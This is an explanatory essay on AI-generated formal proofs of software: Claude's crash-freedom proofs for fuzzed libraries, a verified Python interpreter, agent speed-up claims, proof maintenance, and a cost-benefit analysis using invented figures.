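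A proof can cover inputs of any length by induction, as with sorting. Suppose the program reads one byte at a time in a loop. The proof shows that the reading position starts inside the data, and that if it is inside before one pass through the loop, the program either stops or moves to another position inside. The program can therefore never read past the end.

Claude proved theorems of this kind for 239 fuzz tests in 123 libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts the total length of the proofs at 180 million lines, almost 14 times the length of the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction. Because one line of C usually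 becomes several instructions, these proofs are much longer than seL4's relative to the code they cover. Proof length used to be a stand-in for human labour, but people didn't write these proofs and don't have to read them.

People also had to write very little specification, because a program converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. One Dafny user in an interview study had done something similar by hand, and described it as "generalizing the tests which exist into theorems".

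### What the theorems cover

Like the tests, the proofs check only that the code doesn't crash. If `parse_document` read every document wrongly but never crashed, the theorem would still be true. This is less dangerous than for a program that an AI system writes from scratch, because people already used these libraries. It matters more where Claude changed the code. According to OpenNET, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. A fix that made the library reject every document would also prevent crashes, so maintainers still need ordinary tests to check that it reads documents correctly.

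The bug count is good evidence that years of fuzzing had missed real faults in these libraries. It is weaker evidence that finding them required proofs, since Anthropic itself writes that AI can now easily find bugs. The proofs also give a reason to believe that no more crashes of the same kind remain in the tested paths.

The restriction to "the tested paths" is important because there are fewer than two theorems per library on average, and a function that no fuzz test calls has no theorem. OpenNET also lists problems the proofs don't rule out, such as faults caused by several threads running at once, dynamic linking (loading parts of a program from separate files when it starts), or hardware malfunctions.

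Because the theorems are about machine code, they don't depend on the compiler being correct, which removes a large part of the trusted base. But the machine code is for RISC-V, and most people run these libraries on other processors. An overflow in the C code usually appears on all of them, so the RISC-V proof is decent evidence about the other versions. It doesn't prove them correct, because a compiler may translate the same C differently for each processor.

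Other teams are extending the method to more common processors. Leip (2026), whose company sells security services, presents what he believes is the first published proof covering a complete Linux program in 64-bit x86 code in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. The x86 instructions are harder to model than those of RISC-V. In November, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved security properties of the ARM machine code for the messaging app Signal's encryption library.

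A model of a processor takes a lot of work to write and check, but every later proof about that processor can reuse it. The work per program therefore falls as people verify more programs, whereas a specification that fits only one program can't be reused for others.

### A proof about a Python interpreter's results

In the same project, Claude also proved a stronger kind of theorem. It wrote an interpreter for part of Python in Rust, and used a tool called Verus to prove that the interpreter follows the semantics of CPython, the standard Python interpreter. A semantics describes what each construct in a language does. The theorem covers results as well as crashes, so an interpreter that computed `2 + 2` as 5 wouldn't satisfy it.

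Such a proof would almost certainly beat random tests at catching bugs planted in the interpreter. If a bug makes the interpreter violate its formal semantics, no valid proof that it follows them can exist, so the proof would miss only bugs that the semantics permit. A fair test would also require planting bugs in the semantics, which a proof can't catch but a comparison with the real CPython might.

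The team made that comparison by running more than 1.7 million randomly generated Python programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, according to OpenNET, and the other 850 or so programs were all known edge cases. So even with a proof, the team relied on random tests to find out whether the interpreter behaves like the Python that people use.

### How much faster AI makes the work

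In *lf-lean*, the company Theorem had AI agents translate all 1,276 statements of a verification textbook, *Logical Foundations*, from Rocq into Lean and prove each translation equivalent to the original. The agents did 97% of the statements without help. People solved six of the hardest in about 15 hours, and the agents then finished the other 33. Theorem estimates that proving the translations correct by hand would have taken 2.5 person-years, and calculates a speed-up of more than 350 times.

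The 15 hours were measured, but the 2.5 person-years are Theorem's own estimate of work that nobody did. The 15 hours also exclude the time it took to build the system that sets and marks the tasks. Theorem has an interest in a high estimate because it is a start-up that sells verification and has raised $6 million, as VentureBeat reported.

The project used a program to derive each of its 1,276 specifications from the original Rocq text. People wrote and checked that program once, so reviewers didn't have to approve each specification. Refactoring could work the same way, with the old code as the specification.

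The derivation is harder to get right than it sounds. Theorem explains that under the usual mathematical definition of equivalence, any two true statements are equivalent. If the compiler was correct, translating "my C++ compiler is correct" into the single word "true" would have counted as valid, so the team also required the parts of the two statements to match. An error like this in the generator can affect every theorem it produces, whereas a reviewer who misses one in an ordinary specification approves one bad theorem.

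The agents' success also depended on how the team divided the work. More than 90% of the statements rely on earlier ones, and a model never succeeded when it had to translate more than nine of those earlier statements along with its target. The team gave each agent the finished translations of everything its statement relied on, so it had to add only one new piece. Commercial software that isn't divided this neatly may be harder for agents.

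A project with a person in charge throughout had a much smaller speed-up. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain programs. A borrow checker rejects programs that might misuse references to data. According to Lean's June presentation, the work took 27 working days with Claude instead of an estimated five or six months, making it four or five times as fast. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases. Sergey still had to devise new proof strategies, and the reasoning about function calls alone took two days.

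Theorem's figure includes only the hours that people spent on proofs the agents couldn't finish, while the 27 days cover a whole project that an expert directed. A company verifying its own software for the first time should probably expect something closer to the 27 days, since it will have to develop the definitions as well as the proofs.

### Keeping a proof valid when the code changes

When software changes, a proof about the old version doesn't cover the new one. Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development*, interviewed 14 experienced Dafny users about projects of at least 500 lines, several of which had more than 10,000.

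Verifying a program in Dafny adds work but also saves some, mainly because the verifier shows which parts of the program a change affects. Programmers who came to Dafny from ordinary software engineering especially valued this because they could rewrite code to make it faster without fear of breaking it. With tests alone, a programmer who speeds up a delicate function has to hope that the tests catch any mistakes in the new version.

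Proofs can break even if nobody changes the program. Dafny passes its proof tasks to an automatic solver, which searches for a proof using rules of thumb. A new version of the solver may use different ones and fail to find a proof that the old version found. Developers therefore spend time making their proofs less likely to break, for example by following style rules that make the solver's task easier.

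Review also takes longer. A reviewer of ordinary code reads the change and its tests. In a Dafny project, the reviewer may have to read the changed specification, the changed program, and the code that Dafny generates from it in another language. Participants with a background in formal methods concentrated on the specification, while the software engineers concentrated on the code that would run. A team with only one kind of reviewer could easily neglect what the other kind would check.

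One interviewee contributed an example that shows why the specification deserves the attention. In simplified form:

```dafny
method ApplyDiscount(price: real, percent: real)
  returns (res: real)
  requires 0.0 <= price && 0.0 <= percent <= 100.0
  ensures 0.0 <= res
{
  res := price * (percent / 100.0);
}
```

The `requires` line limits the inputs, and the postcondition is only that the result isn't negative. Dafny failed to prove even this without a hint, because multiplication is hard for its solver. Mugnier and colleagues use the example to illustrate both a missing hint and a missing postcondition, namely that the result is no greater than the price.

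Adding that postcondition wouldn't be enough. If `percent` is the size of the discount and `res` is what the customer pays, a customer with 10% off a $100 order pays $10 instead of $90, and both postconditions still hold. Perhaps `res` is meant to be the amount to subtract, in which case the code is right. Nothing in the specification settles which meaning is intended, but a unit test with an expected result of 90 would show that `res` is the price after the discount.

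The researchers interviewed only fourteen people and found some of them through Dafny's maintainers, so the sample can't represent everyone who has tried verification and probably leaves out people who gave it up. The interviews took place between September 2024 and March 2025, before agents could do much of this work. Agents should now be able to handle most repairs that don't change the specification, as Claude did for Move.

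Engineers can already maintain and extend proofs as part of their normal work on at least one widely used product, Signal. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* reports that proofs about Signal's new encryption code run automatically and raise an error whenever a change breaks an expected condition. Cryspen, which did the verification and sells such services, says the proofs cover only the core of the new code.

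### When a proof is worth the money

A team that already has good tests should add a proof if the losses it would prevent are greater than its cost. Let M be the number of bugs that the team expects its tests to miss over the program's life, r the share of them that the proof would prevent, and L the average loss from one such bug. Let P be the cost of producing the proof, S the cost of writing and reviewing the specification, and U the cost of keeping both up to date. The proof is worth it if

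M × r × L > P + S + U

The share r is easy to overestimate. It excludes bugs outside the theorem, such as slow code or a confusing screen, and it falls further if the specification might be wrong. Reviewers can't be relied on to catch specification errors, because Python programmers accepted about half of the incorrect postconditions they saw.

The following two examples use invented numbers. A cryptographic routine runs on millions of devices. Its tests leave a 10% chance of one serious bug, which would cost $20 million, and a proof would prevent 80% of such bugs. The expected saving from a proof is 0.1 × 0.8 × $20 million, or $1.6 million. The second program is a web form for event sign-ups. Its tests miss three bugs that cost $1,000 each, but a proof would prevent only 20% of them, because most are unclear labels, layout problems or rules the organisers forgot to mention. The expected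 saving is $600.

| Cost in dollars (invented) | Cryptography, by hand | Cryptography, with AI | Web form, by hand | Web form, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producing the proof | 600,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 200 |
| Writing and reviewing the specification | 30,000 | 30,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Repairing the proof after changes | 100,000 | 5,000 | 30,000 | 300 |
| Reviewing the specification after changes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
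| **Total cost** | **731,000** | **66,000** | **75,000** | **5,500** |
| **Expected saving** | **1,600,000** | **1,600,000** | **600** | **600** |

The proof of the cryptographic routine pays for itself even without AI, which fits the fact that people verified cryptography long before language models could help. The proof of the web form would lose money even if AI wrote and repaired it for free, because people would still have to spend $5,000 on the specification to save $600.

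Much of the difference comes from the specification. Cryptographic routines usually implement a published standard that rarely changes and that many experts have read. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes engineers translating such a standard into a formal specification and then proving that the Rust code matches it, with help from AI agents. A company's sign-up form has no published standard, and its requirements may change every month.

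Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can define fairly exactly what an engine must do, but they have no formula for a good seat. He is optimistic about proofs for software like databases and considers it hopeless to verify software like user interfaces as a whole, although people can still prove particular properties of it. For instance, it might be worth proving that one customer can never see another's data through the web form, if a leak would cost a lot more than $1,000.

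AI changes the decision mostly for programs between these extremes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that tests leave an image-opening library with a 50% chance of a bug that would cost $200,000, and that a proof would prevent 60% of such bugs. The proof would then save $60,000 on average. A handwritten proof for $400,000 would not be worth it, but an AI-written one would be if the system could turn an existing fuzz test into a theorem and prove it for a total of $33,000, including review and upkeep. The libraries in Anthropic's project are roughly like this one.

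But the team should also ask what more testing would achieve for the same money. If $5,000 of additional fuzzing would find half of the remaining bugs, the proof would save only $30,000 and no longer be worth $33,000. AI reduces the cost of the proof, but it also makes tests better, which reduces M on the other side of the inequality. Teams that compare a new proof with last year's test suite will therefore tend to buy too many proofs.

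### The costs that have fallen and the ones that haven't

Producing and repairing proofs now take far less labour. In the invented figures for cryptography, the specification costs the same in dollars as before, but it makes up almost half the cost of a machine-written proof, compared with about 4% for a handwritten one.

People may still have to trust a lot of text. The Signal proofs are about 6.5 million lines long, and Chaudhuri and colleagues report that they rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor model, or one line for every 250 lines of proof. At an assumed but reasonable pace of 100 lines an hour, reviewing the trusted lines would take 260 hours, or more than six working weeks. Some of that work benefits other projects, which can use the same processor model.

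El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured a similar ratio for ten results in mathematics and computer science that OpenAI published in August 2026 with Lean proofs. The proofs take up 20.6 MB, 379 times as much as the 55.6 KB of statements that people must check. But those statements contain 218 definitions written specially for them, instead of definitions that other mathematicians had already examined. Four weeks after publication, people were still arguing about whether one of the ten formal statements meant what it was supposed to.

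Companies that use AI for proofs describe the same shift. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that writing the trusted base was harder than writing the proofs, which Claude could produce with little human involvement. The work also exposed a technical error in 30 pages of mathematics. One of Succinct's protocols kept information secret in a slightly weaker sense than the company had claimed, though this made no difference in practice.

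AI can draft specifications quickly, but Lean can accept a draft that is wrong. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which 89.5% of an agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematics passed Lean's basic checks, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. Somebody has to find the 29% that passed but had the wrong meaning. People avoid much of this work when they can take the specification from an existing fuzz test, a published standard or the old version of a program. These are the cases where AI has reduced the total work, not just the work of writing the proof.

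The word "verified" is also less informative when proofs are easy to produce. When a proof took 20 person-years, as Keles points out, researchers staked their reputations on it, other experts reviewed it, and people built further systems on top of it. Nobody would have spent that long on a trivial theorem. An agent can now prove one in minutes, so customers can no longer assume from a proof that anybody thought hard about what to prove. Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead to name the properties they proved and all the proof's assumptions. Writing that list takes little effort, but a reviewer still has to read it.
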